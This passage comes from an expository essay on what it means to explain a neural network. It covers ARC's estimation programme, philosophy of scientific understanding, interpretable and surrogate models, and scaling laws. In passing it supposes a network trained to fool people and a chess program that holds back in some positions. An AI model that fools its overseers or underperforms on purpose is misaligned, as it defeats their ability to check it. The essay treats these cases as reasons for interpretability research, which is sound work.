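- 22 bits for the fact that in the other two regions the constants are equal to within one part in 2¹¹, at 11 bits each.

The total is about 40 bits. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the amount of selection that training had to do, and so considers the model fully understood. The calculation takes a handful of operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate. This explanation can also be put into words. The model compares the two numbers and goes wrong only when they are almost equal.

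The next model has 32 weights, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. Even at this size, checking every region one by one would be too laborious to count as a good explanation, so the researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases. Their estimate was roughly as efficient as sampling, and ARC says it more or less understands the model, though with less confidence.

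ARC's researchers could not explain the 432-weight model described earlier. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so there are too many to go through. The researchers had interpreted five of the model's 16 internal values, and these suggested a good way to find the second-largest number. They built a network by hand that uses the same idea with 22 internal values and is right 99% of the time. But they could not match most of the trained model's internal values to those of the hand-built network, so they still did not know how the trained model finds the second-largest number.

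ARC has publicly challenged people to estimate this model's 95.3% accuracy from its weights as efficiently as sampling does, and would consider success a major breakthrough. In the comments on his 2026 post, Christiano wrote that ARC still could not explain even the simplest networks to its own standard. One reader replied that he had calculated the 95.3% exactly from the weights, but he keeps his code private, so the claim is hard to check.

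### Success with networks that have learned nothing

ARC has done much better with random networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain networks in which every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next. They set the weights at random and estimated the average output over inputs drawn from a bell curve, without running any inputs through the network.

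The method follows the whole distribution of inputs through the layers. It describes the distribution by its cumulants, a series of statistics that starts with the averages and covariances and then measures how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. The algorithm uses the cumulants at one layer to approximate those at the next, until it reaches the output. Keeping more cumulants gives a better estimate if the network is wide enough, but takes more computation.

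For the same amount of computing, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 in networks with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 in networks with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues also proved that for any fixed depth their method beats sampling once the network is wide enough, although the proof assumes networks somewhat different from those in the experiments.

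The results for rare events are most relevant to ARC's purpose. With a budget equivalent to 5,695 samples, the method estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with an error below 30%. Sampling with the same budget would usually find no such event.

This is good evidence that deduction can beat sampling, but not much evidence about how to explain a trained network. Random weights contain no learned structure for an explanation to describe, and the estimator worked without an explanation. When the researchers used their method to train a small network, the method was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because its guarantees cover only random weights. In 2026 ARC opened a contest for better methods, also for random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes. AIcrowd, the platform that runs the contest, describes trained networks as the ultimate goal and "remarkably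 hard".

### Christiano's two bets

Christiano reduces ARC's programme to two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations. When people simulate billiard balls or count prime numbers, the results often surprise them at first, but in essentially every case someone has eventually understood the process well enough to predict them approximately. Mathematicians and physicists mostly take this for granted. Machine learning is the exception, because anyone can measure how often a language model solves a given type of mathematics problem, but nobody can calculate the rate by analysing the model. Christiano thinks networks differ from other computations only in being more complex, and that this bet is very likely to succeed.

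The second bet is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. ARC hopes that a process similar to training could find the explanation. Christiano puts the odds of this below 50%. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.

Most of the doubt is therefore about whether anyone can find these explanations. A person could accept the first bet, that every network has an explanation in ARC's sense, and still expect that nobody will ever find one for a system that matters.

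### What people would learn from it

A reader of Christiano's post asked what an explanation of a chess program would look like if both bets succeeded. Christiano answered that it should allow an estimator to predict how often the program beats a given opponent from a given position, with less computing than playing the games would take. No one could use the explanation to teach another person the rules of chess. The results would also never include a statement that the program was not trying to win, because the word "trying" would not appear in them. If the program did hold back in certain positions, the estimated chance of winning would be lower there.

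The bank's auditor could use something like this. She could ask for the approval rate in each district, or among tenants who had recently moved, and see where it dropped. By asking many such questions, she might work out that short tenancies were lowering the approval rate in the south. The unreadable explanation would then lead to a readable one, but only because a person chose the questions and interpreted the answers. The unreadable explanation would not directly help an applicant who had been refused.

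### Can anyone find the explanations?

In an early account of its plans, ARC said they were most likely to fail at the search for explanations. It had originally hoped that an explanation would need no more parameters than the network, so that finding the explanation would be no harder than training the network. ARC found a difficulty with this in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules. Explaining a regularity in the grid may require describing gliders, small patterns that travel across it, and such patterns can take far more space to describe than the rules do. ARC answered that a search could find gliders about as quickly as they arise by chance in the simulation. This resolves the difficulty in this example, but ARC had only a plausible conjecture that the same is true in general.

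Cryptography presents a more serious obstacle. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that no efficient method can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If someone scrambled a network this way, studying its finished weights would not help explain it. An ARC researcher gives this as a reason to study training, when the structure first enters the weights. He also concedes that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial case of using learned structure to improve an estimate.

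If ARC has to watch the training, an auditor who receives only the finished network may be unable to explain it. A bank that licenses its scoring system from a vendor would depend on the vendor to produce the explanation during training.

### Data from the real world

The principle also assumes that somebody can describe the inputs mathematically. That is easy for random bits, but ARC accepts that describing loan applicants or chatbot users requires collecting samples. For example, if the inputs follow a bell curve with an unknown centre, an estimator can use the samples to locate the centre and then deduce the network's average output from the curve.

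The ARC researcher responds to the concern that this reintroduces sampling by arguing that extrapolating from samples is safe for the inputs but not for the network. He says training has shaped the network to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, while nothing has shaped nature for that purpose. This distinction is reasonable for homework questions but less so for loan applications, because applicants may learn which answers raise their scores and change what they write. The researcher adds that ARC has spent very little time on the problem, though in recent months it has become a series of specific technical questions.

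### Trusting the estimator

People who cannot read an explanation have to trust the algorithm that reads it. ARC does not require that algorithm to check the explanation, mainly because some facts have no short proof. If the training process tried a huge number of networks and kept one with an improbably high average output, an algorithm that watched the process could record this in π, but an estimator that sees only the finished network would have to accept the statement without checking it. ARC says that requiring verification would multiply the permitted computing time by the number of weights, and doubts that this would be practical. It relies instead on a guarantee that the whole procedure is accurate on average over the randomness of training.

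Such a guarantee would be very valuable if ARC could prove it for real networks. Without a proof, people could test the estimator only on events common enough to count. They could easily check an estimate of one in a thousand by sampling, but no test could check an estimate of 10⁻¹⁸. A hidden connection, like the phrase that set off all three conditions, could make that estimate wrong by a factor of billions.

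ARC's best answer is that people can understand a method without understanding everything it processes. A wide network has far too many cumulants for anyone to take in, but a mathematician can read the theorem of Wu and colleagues and see why the calculation works. If ARC finds a similar theorem for trained networks, people will still have to understand the estimator, even if they never understand the explanations it uses.

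## The view that nothing is explained until a person can grasp it

ARC would count a network as explained once an algorithm could work out its behaviour from its structure. Many philosophers and scientists would say that nothing had been explained yet. They think an explanation has to help someone understand, and that a calculation nobody can follow only produces a result.

The more careful defenders of this view treat understanding as an ability, which other people can test, rather than as a feeling. They do so because people sometimes feel they grasp something without having the ability that should go with that feeling, as a later section describes.

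### Seeing what follows without calculating

*A contextual approach to scientific understanding* (de Regt and Dieks, 2005) influentially defines a theory as intelligible to a group of scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation. Henk de Regt developed this definition in his 2017 book *Understanding Scientific Understanding*. He adds that scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if they have an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, agrees with observation and does not contradict itself.

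De Regt and Dieks give the example of a gas heated in a closed container. We can picture the gas as molecules flying about and bouncing off the walls. Heating makes them move faster, so they hit the walls harder and more often, and the pressure rises. Someone with this picture can also see that squeezing the gas into half the space will raise the pressure, because the molecules will reach the walls more often. The University of Calgary's *Pressure and Temperature*, a page from a chemistry textbook, uses the same collisions to explain why the air in a hot-air balloon expands.

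The picture also agrees with the exact theory. Suppose the temperature goes from 300 to 330 kelvin, a rise of 10%. The speed of the molecules grows with the square root of the temperature, so it rises by about 4.9%. Each collision is then 4.9% harder, and collisions are 4.9% more frequent:

1.049 × 1.049 ≈ 1.10

The gas law gives the same 10% rise in pressure. A student who knew only the law could calculate the rise but would not know that it has two equal causes.

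De Regt compares a theory with an oracle that makes the same correct predictions. In a passage that *Understanding Physics* (2021) quotes, he argues that scientists would not settle for the oracle, because they want to know how the predictions come about. A theory that was also a black box would not tell them. ARC's estimator would be rather like an oracle to the bank's auditor, because she would have to find the reasons behind its answers herself.

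This criterion doesn't require a picture. Lord Kelvin claimed in the nineteenth century that physicists understand a subject only if they can make a mechanical model of it. De Regt writes in *Kelvin's dictum revived* that quantum theory refuted this as a general rule, and that visualisation is just one effective way to see how a system produces its behaviour. The criterion doesn't require plain words either, so the cancer specialists whom Emmert-Streib and colleagues imagine could meet it.

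Grasping an account is also no substitute for calculating what it predicts. In 1856 August Krönig used the molecular picture to calculate how much more heat a gas needs to warm up at constant pressure than at constant volume. He got a ratio of 1.67, whereas the measured ratio for air was about 1.42. His picture was easy to follow, but his molecules could only travel from place to place. *Understanding Physics* recounts how Rudolf Clausius added internal motions, which allowed Maxwell and Boltzmann to calculate a ratio of 1.40.

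De Regt's criterion is also only a sufficient condition for intelligibility, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Understanding Scientific Understanding* points out. Under the criterion, a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can see its consequences without calculating, but it may also be intelligible in other ways, which de Regt doesn't spell out. So the criterion alone cannot show that an unreadable explanation explains nothing.

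### Correct results that left experts wanting more

The better evidence for this view comes from experts who had a correct result and were still dissatisfied. The best-known example is the four-colour theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976. Under this theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Appel and Haken listed well over a thousand arrangements of countries and showed that every map must contain at least one. A computer then took more than a thousand hours to check that none of these arrangements can occur in a smallest map that needs five colours, so no such map can exist.

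Thomas Tymoczko, in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), argued that mathematicians had always been able to read a proof through and check it. Nobody could do that with the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem, so accepting the theorem meant accepting something like the result of an experiment. But in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version that a proof-checking program verified in its entirety, which left very little room for error.

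Many mathematicians still didn't understand why the four-color theorem was true. William Thurston had already written in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that the controversy over its computer-assisted proof came from a desire for that understanding and had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true. He compared these mathematicians with people new to computing who print a table of the first 10,000 primes and then find that they didn't really want it.

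This is a difficult example for anyone who thinks a machine-checked explanation is fully satisfactory, but it doesn't show that the proof explains nothing. A mathematician can follow the proof's strategy, which dates back to the nineteenth century, and only the list of cases is too long for a person to work through. Perhaps no shorter reason exists, and ARC would then say that the list is the explanation, as it does for a network that has memorised facts.

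Climate scientists have a similar complaint about programs they wrote themselves. In *The Gap between Simulation and Understanding in Climate Modeling* (2005), Isaac Held observed that the most detailed models were getting better at simulating the climate while theorists studied much simpler systems, with too little connecting the two. He argued that people come to understand a complex system by relating it to simpler ones. Biologists can study bacteria, fruit flies and mice on the way to human beings, but climate scientists have to build their own series of simpler systems, for example by removing the continents or the moisture and seeing which features of the climate remain. These simpler models also have a practical use, because modellers can't find out why two detailed models predict different future rainfall just by running them again.

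Gelens, Fábregas-Tejeda and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating is not always understanding*, apply the complaint to cell biology by comparing two models of the cycle that makes the cells of a frog embryo divide about every 40 minutes. The detailed model has 13 adjustable parameters. Two are the rates at which the cell makes and destroys a protein called cyclin, and the other 11 describe the chemistry in between. The small model replaces that chemistry with a response curve that biologists have measured directly, leaving three adjustable parameters.

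Both models reproduce the cycle. Gelens and colleagues tried many pairs of values for the two cyclin rates. In the detailed model, about 85% of the pairs could give the right period, because the other 11 parameters could be adjusted to compensate. In the small model, only about 2% could. Someone who measures the period therefore learns a lot about the cyclin rates from the small model but hardly anything from the detailed one.

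Gelens and colleagues argue that fitting the detailed model to the measured curve would not help much, because a great many combinations of its 11 parameters produce the same curve. They are responding to the possible objection that the comparison is unfair, since only the small model has the curve built in. They accept that some very large simulations give biologists insight, such as those that track hundreds of thousands of protein filaments, because a handful of measurable rules govern all the filaments. They also call their claim about whole-cell models "contingent, not principled", since nobody has yet analysed those models thoroughly.

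The comparison applies only partly to AI. Biologists don't know the true values of their parameters, whereas the bank can read every weight in its network. But the warning about matching outputs still applies. Many different mechanisms can produce the same outputs, so a surrogate that reproduces the network's decisions may reach them in a different way.

### Why should an explanation be simple?

People who want explanations they can grasp usually want simple ones, but they give quite different reasons for this.

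Some of the reasons are psychological. Tim Miller, in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), reviewed more than 250 papers on how people explain things to one another. He found that explanations are contrastive, as Weld and Bansal also say, and selective. People rarely expect the full list of causes, and they pick out one or two, often whatever was unusual. They also tend to find causes more satisfying than probabilities. Explaining is social too, because what someone says depends on what the listener already believes.

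Contrast can shorten an explanation without leaving out anything the person asked about, while selection makes the answer incomplete. The bank's network uses forty facts about an applicant, and a complete account of her score would involve them all. But if she asks why it refused her and approved her neighbour, who matches her on 36 of the forty, the other four are enough to explain the difference. If the bank then mentions only her debts, because they mattered most, it has selected, and part of the answer is missing.

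Simplicity might also be a sign that an explanation is true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, argue for this in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the causal processes inside neural networks. They begin with a case in which two groups of researchers produced plausible explanations of the same model but proposed incompatible mechanisms. To help people choose between such explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi list "explanatory virtues", properties that they believe make an explanation more likely to be true. For example, a good explanation should fit new data as well as old, and should be hard to adjust when contrary evidence turns up.

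Another virtue, co-explanation, rewards an explanation for tying facts together. For two facts, it is

log₂ [ P(both facts, given the explanation) ÷ (P(first fact, given the explanation) × P(second fact, given the explanation)) ].

Suppose someone explains the bank's 18-point gap by saying that the network penalizes people for short stays at an address, but can't say how heavily. A heavy penalty would produce a gap in the south and another in a port district where tenants move often, while a light one would produce neither. If each gap has a probability of 0.5 and both together have a probability of 0.45, the explanation's score is log₂(0.45 ÷ (0.5 × 0.5)), or about 0.85 bits. Two unrelated explanations, one for each gap, would score zero.

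Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer three measures of an explanation's simplicity: the number of things it assumes, its length in bits, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. They admit that researchers have not settled which to use. The choice makes a practical difference for sparse autoencoders, for example, which break up a network's internal activity into separate features. Researchers avoided splitting features needlessly when they judged these tools by description length instead of by how few features were active at once.

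None of the three measures considers whether a reader can understand the explanation, so an explanation could do well on all of them and still be incomprehensible. For example, logicians can define "and", "or", "not" and "if" using a single connective that means "not both" and is usually written ↑. This keeps the vocabulary small, but "A or B" becomes (A↑A)↑(B↑B), and everyday reasoning becomes very hard to follow. The argument that simplicity is a sign of truth therefore gives little support to the claim that people must be able to grasp an explanation. ARC's surprise accounting also rewards brevity.

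In *Why We Care About Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) connect simplicity to people. They say that a system understands a subject if it has a model of how the subject's parts are related that lets it predict data and therefore store them more compactly. Kepler understood the planets better than his predecessor Tycho Brahe because Kepler's three laws could replace much of Brahe's book of observations. Someone who copied the book in shorthand would also compress it, but would learn only about the notation, not the planets.

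In symbols, whoever forms a model M of some data D tries to make

L(D given M) + λ × L(M)

as small as possible. L is length in bits. The first term is what the model fails to predict, the second is the length of the model itself, and λ sets how much simplicity matters.

Some invented figures for the bank show what λ does. Writing down 10,000 of the network's decisions takes about 10,000 bits. The surrogate tree gets 94% of them right. It takes 300 bits to write down, and correcting its mistakes takes about 3,300 more. The network needs no corrections, but its 100,000 weights, at 16 bits each, take up 1.6 million bits. With λ at 1, the tree is by far the better model. For ten million decisions, though, the tree would need about 3.3 million bits of corrections, and the network would be better. Someone who set λ at 3 would count the network as 4.8 million bits and still prefer the tree.

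Queloz and Beckmann think people's limited memories only partly explain why anyone would set λ so high. People also need to find out quickly whom to trust and whom to learn from. A doctor earns trust by giving a short account of a diagnosis, and a teacher has to pass on in a few hours what took years to learn. Models with a few principles that someone can state meet both needs better.

A network trained only for accuracy is not under this pressure. Queloz and Beckmann expect it to develop what they call "opaque understanding", which has great predictive power but is too complex for anyone to communicate. They put large climate models in the same category. Their account of the origin of the preference for simplicity is plausible, but it is a philosophical hypothesis that they have not tested. It is also awkward for the view that understanding must be human, because an opaque network may already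 understand loans but lack a way to pass that understanding on.

### Models that people can read from the start

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would avoid the problem by not using opaque models for important decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that a simplified explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the original everywhere, people could use the explanation instead.

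Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Its formula is secret and may use more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin and her colleagues used an algorithm to find a very short list of rules that does the same task. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. On records from one Florida county, it was about as accurate as COMPAS. A defendant's lawyer can see that the rules use age and sex, though whether a court should use them in this way is a separate question.

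Rudin denies that readable models are generally less accurate when the data consist of meaningful facts in a table. Her mathematical reason is that if a great many different models fit the data about equally well, there is a good chance that one of them is simple.

Later comparisons mostly support her. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning methods on twenty tabular datasets. Additive models are sums of separate terms, like the pneumonia model described earlier. The researchers found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. But the opaque methods are improving too. Hollmann and colleagues (2025) reported in *Nature* that TabPFN, a large network trained in advance on millions of artificial tables, clearly outperformed earlier methods on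 tables of up to 10,000 rows.

Readable models do not always give people much understanding. In *It's Just Not That Easy*, Bell and colleagues (2022) asked people to work with models for problems in education and housing. They found that participants could understand black boxes about as well as models designed for interpretability.

For a bank that uses forty facts about each applicant, a readable model would probably lose little or no accuracy, and the bank could find out by building one. When the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in 2018 for explaining black-box models of home-equity loans, Rudin's team submitted a readable model instead, and it was about as accurate as the black boxes. But nobody has built a readable model that can write like a modern chatbot. Rudin's advice is therefore strongest where people have a choice of models, and it cannot help explain an opaque system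 already in use.

### Part of the explanation, or only of telling it?

The philosopher Carl Hempel gave the classic reply to this view in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965). He accepted that explaining something to a person means making it intelligible to that person, but he thought philosophers of science needed a concept of explanation that did not depend on the audience. He compared it with mathematical proof, whose validity does not depend on whether a particular student finds it convincing. For Hempel, a scientific explanation was an argument that derives what happened from general laws and particular conditions, and how easily people could follow it was a question for psychologists.

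On this account, the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem is complete, and the mathematicians who wanted more were asking for a better way to communicate it. They seem to have wanted something else. Appel and Haken understood their proof better than anyone, but they could not have removed the dissatisfaction by explaining it more clearly, because a short conceptual proof, if one exists, has to be discovered.

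De Regt argues that scientists have to construct explanations from their theories. To explain how a particular gas behaves, for example, they must decide what to ignore and which approximations to make, and this takes skill in using the theory. They cannot do this if the theory is unintelligible to them, so intelligibility matters before anyone tries to communicate the result.

De Regt's argument is a good one about human science, but it depends on people doing the work. If ARC's search succeeded, one algorithm would construct the explanation and another would use it, without any scientist exercising judgement about the particular network. The argument would then show only that the designers of the algorithms need to understand their methods, which ARC already accepts.

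Being easy to grasp also isn't enough to make something an explanation. The review of de Regt's book raises the concern that a just-so story, invented to fit the facts, might satisfy all his conditions. De Regt also accepts that in some contexts the length of a shadow explains the height of the flagpole that casts it. Most people would say this is backwards, even if they can easily follow the geometry.

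Some of this dispute is about the word "explain". Queloz and Beckmann treat explaining mainly as an act of communication, which succeeds only when the listener forms a working model of the subject. In that sense, nobody has explained the bank's network until somebody has understood it. But they also recognise a sense, closer to Hempel's, in which one fact explains another whether or not anyone says so. The short tenancies might explain the southern refusals even if the auditor never finds out. Saying that "nothing is explained" until a person grasps it confuses the two senses. It is more defensible to say that nobody understands the network yet, and that a formal explanation may not be enough to change this.

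### Whose grasp counts?

Whether a theory is intelligible, in de Regt's sense, always depends on who is using it. A set of equations might be intelligible to the bank's analysts, unintelligible to its auditor and useless to the refused applicant. Requiring that people grasp an explanation can therefore mean that somebody must understand the system, that the people responsible for it must, or that everyone affected by it must. De Regt's arguments support only the first requirement, and the other two need separate reasons, perhaps from ethics or law.

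*Understanding Physics* argues that de Regt's standard is too low even for specialists. Physicists who use textbook quantum mechanics pass his test because they develop an excellent feeling for its consequences, but the theory doesn't specify what a quantum system is made of or what happens in a measurement. The paper also asks how many scientists must find a theory intelligible before it counts, and what to say when two rival theories each have a group of successful users. It concludes that a deeper understanding requires knowing what the parts of a system are and how they produce its behaviour. By that standard, a loan officer who had learned from long experience to guess the network's scores would not understand the network.

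Other philosophers tie understanding less closely to grasping. Malfatti argues that understanding something to the highest conceivable degree requires intelligibility, accuracy and truth, among other things, but that grasping is not a reasonable condition.

A second AI system might also be able to grasp the bank's network. Suppose it could look at the network, predict without an exact calculation what would happen if rents rose in the south, and answer the auditor's questions about it. It would count as understanding the network under Queloz and Beckmann's definition, which refers to "a cognitive system" rather than a person. Someone who insists on human grasp would have to say what is still missing. They might reply that the auditor has to decide whether the bank may keep using the network, and that without some understanding of her own she could only trust the second system's answers.

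## The view that a simple, knowingly incomplete account is the right aim

The bank's auditor may not need to understand everything about the network to make her decision. A short account that is wrong in places might be enough, if she knows where it is wrong. People who take this view reject the choice between full precision and plain words. They point out that scientists have long learned from models they knew to be false, and they would judge explanations of AI by the same standards as those models.

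### Useful falsehoods

An idealisation is a deliberate falsehood in a scientific model. The usual example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure P and volume V of a gas to its amount n and temperature T (R is a constant). The model behind it treats molecules as points that never attract one another. Real molecules take up space and do attract one another, and the van der Waals equation adds a correction for each of these facts. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin, the two formulas give these pressures:

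| Volume | Ideal gas law | Van der Waals equation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 24.6 litres | 1.00 atmosphere | 0.996 atmospheres |
| 0.5 litres | 49 atmospheres | 39 atmospheres |

The simple law is almost exact for the thin gas and about 25% too high for the compressed one. Physicists know this, so they can tell when to use the law.

The philosopher Catherine Elgin calls such assumptions "felicitous falsehoods" and argues that a model need only be true enough for its purpose. The assumption that molecules don't attract each other is so obviously false that a competent reader takes it to mean that attraction hardly matters at ordinary pressures.

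Angela Potochnik, another philosopher, argues that an idealisation can also leave out important causes. Vampire bats have to feed every night, and a bat may regurgitate blood for another that finds no food. To explain how this habit could evolve, biologists use a game in which the same two bats meet repeatedly, and a bat that helps those who helped it does better in the long run. They assume an infinite population that reproduces asexually. In a real colony, chance and sexual reproduction strongly affect which traits spread, but Potochnik thinks the modellers have to leave them out to show the long-run benefit of sharing.

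These two idealisations have to be defended differently. The gas law predicts pressures well because the forces it neglects are small. The bat model would poorly predict how many bats in a given cave will share blood next year, because it leaves out things that affect the number. It only helps explain why sharing can benefit the sharer at all.

### Simple models of an opaque one

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, applies this philosophy to AI. His main example is LIME, a program that explains single decisions. To explain the bank's refusal, LIME would make many slightly altered copies of the application and have the network score each one. It would then fit a simple formula to the scores, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. With invented figures, the result might be

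score ≈ 0.52 − 0.03 × (extra debt, in thousands) + 0.01 × (extra years at the address).

The network computes nothing like this, and for a very different applicant the formula would be badly wrong. Critics conclude that such explanations are rationalisations, made-up reasons that give people a false impression of understanding. Fleisher accepts that the formula works differently from the network and sometimes gives a different answer, but he denies that this makes it worthless, because the same is true of the gas law and the bat model. The formula is simple enough to follow. It gives most of the forty facts a weight of zero, which shows the applicant that they made little difference here. It also leaves out drastic changes to her circumstances and so focuses on the ones she could realistically make.

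On Fleisher's definition, she understands the refusal if she accepts an explanation that contains information about its causes and she can use that information, for example to work out how much debt to pay off.

His defence is one of principle, and he admits that different methods often disagree about which facts mattered most in the same decision and that successful uses may be rare at present. He also limits how much idealisation an applicant should accept. The formula may leave out small influences, but if the bank says it refused her because her income was too low, then low income must really have driven the decision.

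Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, prefers surrogates of the whole system, such as short decision trees, because he thinks people need a general picture before they can reason about what would have happened in another case. He thinks these surrogates fit neither of the two usual kinds of idealisation. Physicists use the first kind to get around a calculation they cannot yet do, and hope to restore the missing detail later, but restoring all the detail to a surrogate would only reproduce the network. The second kind keeps only the true causes that made a difference. Researchers can usually build several equally accurate surrogates that rely on different facts, so Páez sees no unique set of causes for a surrogate to capture.

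He therefore judges a surrogate as a tool. It has to match the original system reasonably well, and studies have to show that its intended users can work with it. In one of his examples, researchers extracted a decision tree from a random forest that sorts patients into high and low risk of diabetes. In a questionnaire, people used the tree to work out what would change a classification and to identify groups at high risk.

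A simple model can perform as well as a complex one without describing it. Researchers used 165,000 cases to build a checklist for deciding whether to release defendants before trial. The checklist considers only a defendant's age and any previous failure to appear in court, yet it performed about as well as random forests that could use 64 facts. But two models that are each right 80% of the time can disagree in as many as 40% of cases if they make their mistakes on different people. Since the researchers fitted the checklist to court records and not to the forests' decisions, it is closer to the readable replacements that Rudin recommends than to an explanation of an opaque model.

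### From the network to the world

Páez suggests that patients could use the diabetes tree to change their habits, because lowering their cholesterol and using less tobacco can together move them out of the high-risk class. This use goes beyond explaining the forest, since the patient wants to know what would protect her health.

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that using an explanation of a model to explain the world requires additional evidence. A model is reliable if its predictions match what happens in the world, and an explanation is faithful if it matches the model. Neither check covers how the world produces its outcomes. Oh and Jin conclude that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly reliable model would not, by itself, show why the outcomes occur.

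Suppose doctors prescribe a drug mainly to people who show early signs of diabetes. Taking the drug would then be an excellent predictor of diabetes, and a faithful tree would give it a prominent place. A patient who stopped taking it would move to the low-risk side of the tree without becoming healthier.

Oh and Jin allow a weaker kind of understanding of the world, in which the explanation suggests how the outcomes might come about. Even this requires outside support, such as an established theory or a way to test the suggestion, because the chain alone cannot show whether the suggestion is a promising hypothesis or an accident of the training data.

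Their argument doesn't undermine what Fleisher and Páez say about understanding the network itself. A faithful surrogate can show the auditor whether the network marks people down for short tenancies, but the bank has to study borrowers to find out whether those people really are worse borrowers.

### A board that segregates itself

The same problem arises in Schelling's checkerboard, a model anyone can follow, in which a coin moves if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. Working through the arithmetic shows how much happens on the board that is not stated in the rule.

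Take a coin with eight neighbours. Two of its own kind would be 25%, so it needs at least three. If someone scatters equal numbers of pennies and dimes at random, the chance that a coin has two or fewer of its own kind is

(1 + 8 + 28) ÷ 256 ≈ 14%.

About six coins in seven can therefore stay put, and the board is well mixed. But every move changes the count for other coins. Suppose a dime with three dimes among its eight neighbours loses one of them. Only two of its seven remaining neighbours, or 29%, are now dimes, so it must move too. The dime that left may land beside a penny that had two pennies among six neighbours. That penny's share drops from 33% to 29%, so it must also move. The moves stop only when every coin has enough neighbours of its own kind, and by then the coins have usually clustered. In Uri Wilensky's version for the simulation program NetLogo, the average share of like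 neighbours rises from about 50% to about 70%.

This fully explains, in a few sentences, why the board segregates. It may not explain why a city does, because rents could produce the same map by sorting people with different incomes into different streets, and so could landlords who turned one group away. Reproducing the pattern shows only that the model's mechanism would be sufficient to produce it. Ravichandran (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology*, therefore treats reproducing a phenomenon and explaining it as separate uses of a social model.

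Sociologists have also questioned whether the mechanism works with realistic preferences. Elizabeth Bruch and Robert Mare reported in 2006 that strong segregation appeared in their simulations only if people had a sharp threshold like Schelling's. Survey answers suggested that people respond more gradually, and when the simulated people did so, their preferences alone did not segregate the city. Arnout van de Rijt, David Siegel and Michael Macy disputed this result in 2009.

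Schelling's model shows, without any evidence about cities, that a segregated map doesn't prove the residents wanted segregation. To explain why a particular city is segregated, researchers need the kind of evidence about real preferences that Sullivan describes.

### A law that predicts without saying why

Researchers have found simple formulas for the aggregate behaviour of neural networks too. The best known are scaling laws, which predict how well a language model will do from its size and the amount of text used to train it. A common form is

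L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

- L is the loss, the model's average surprise at each new word or piece of a word (a token) in text it has not seen. Lower is better.
- N is the number of weights.
- D is the number of tokens in the training text.
- E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and text, because nobody can predict language perfectly.
- A and a determine how much loss comes from having too few weights, and how quickly it shrinks as N grows.
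- B and b do the same for text.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and published these estimates in 2022: E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. DeepMind's largest model at the time, Gopher, had 280 billion weights and had trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of

1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 ≈ 1.99.

Most of the avoidable loss comes from the shortage of text. A model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens would need a similar amount of computing, and its predicted loss is

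1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

DeepMind built this smaller model, called Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on most tests.

The law is precise, successful and easy to put into words: more weights and more text both help, with diminishing returns. But it doesn't explain why the loss falls in this way, or why a is 0.34 and not 0.5. Hoffmann and colleagues chose the form of the equation and fitted the five constants to their results. When researchers at Epoch AI reconstructed part of the data in 2024, they got noticeably different constants, with b at about 0.37, and there was no theory to predict which value to expect.

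Simon and colleagues group scaling laws with simple empirical laws of physics such as Boyle's law, under which the pressure of a gas rises as its volume falls. Physicists used Boyle's law for about two centuries before they could explain it in terms of molecules.

### Two weights in a row

Learning mechanics, the theory that Simon and colleagues hope for, would supply the missing reasons. It would describe coarse aggregate statistics, such as a network's loss, and leave out what each weight does. It would aim more for accurate predictions of typical behaviour than for worst-case guarantees. Researchers could work towards it by studying networks so simple that their training can be solved exactly, then seeing which lessons carry over to real networks.

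Deep linear networks are a good example. They have several layers but no ReLU or other non-linear step. The smallest has two weights in a row:

output = w₂ × w₁ × input.

All it can do is multiply the input by p = w₁w₂. Suppose the right answer is always s times the input, so that s is the strength of the pattern in the data. Training changes each weight in proportion to the remaining error and to the other weight:

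rate of change of w₁ = w₂ × (s − p)
rate of change of w₂ = w₁ × (s − p)

If the two weights start out equal, it follows that

rate of change of p = 2p × (s − p).

When p is tiny, so is the right-hand side, and almost nothing happens. As p grows, learning speeds up, then it slows again as p approaches s. If p starts at p₀, it reaches half of s at time

t = ln(s/p₀ − 1) ÷ 2s.

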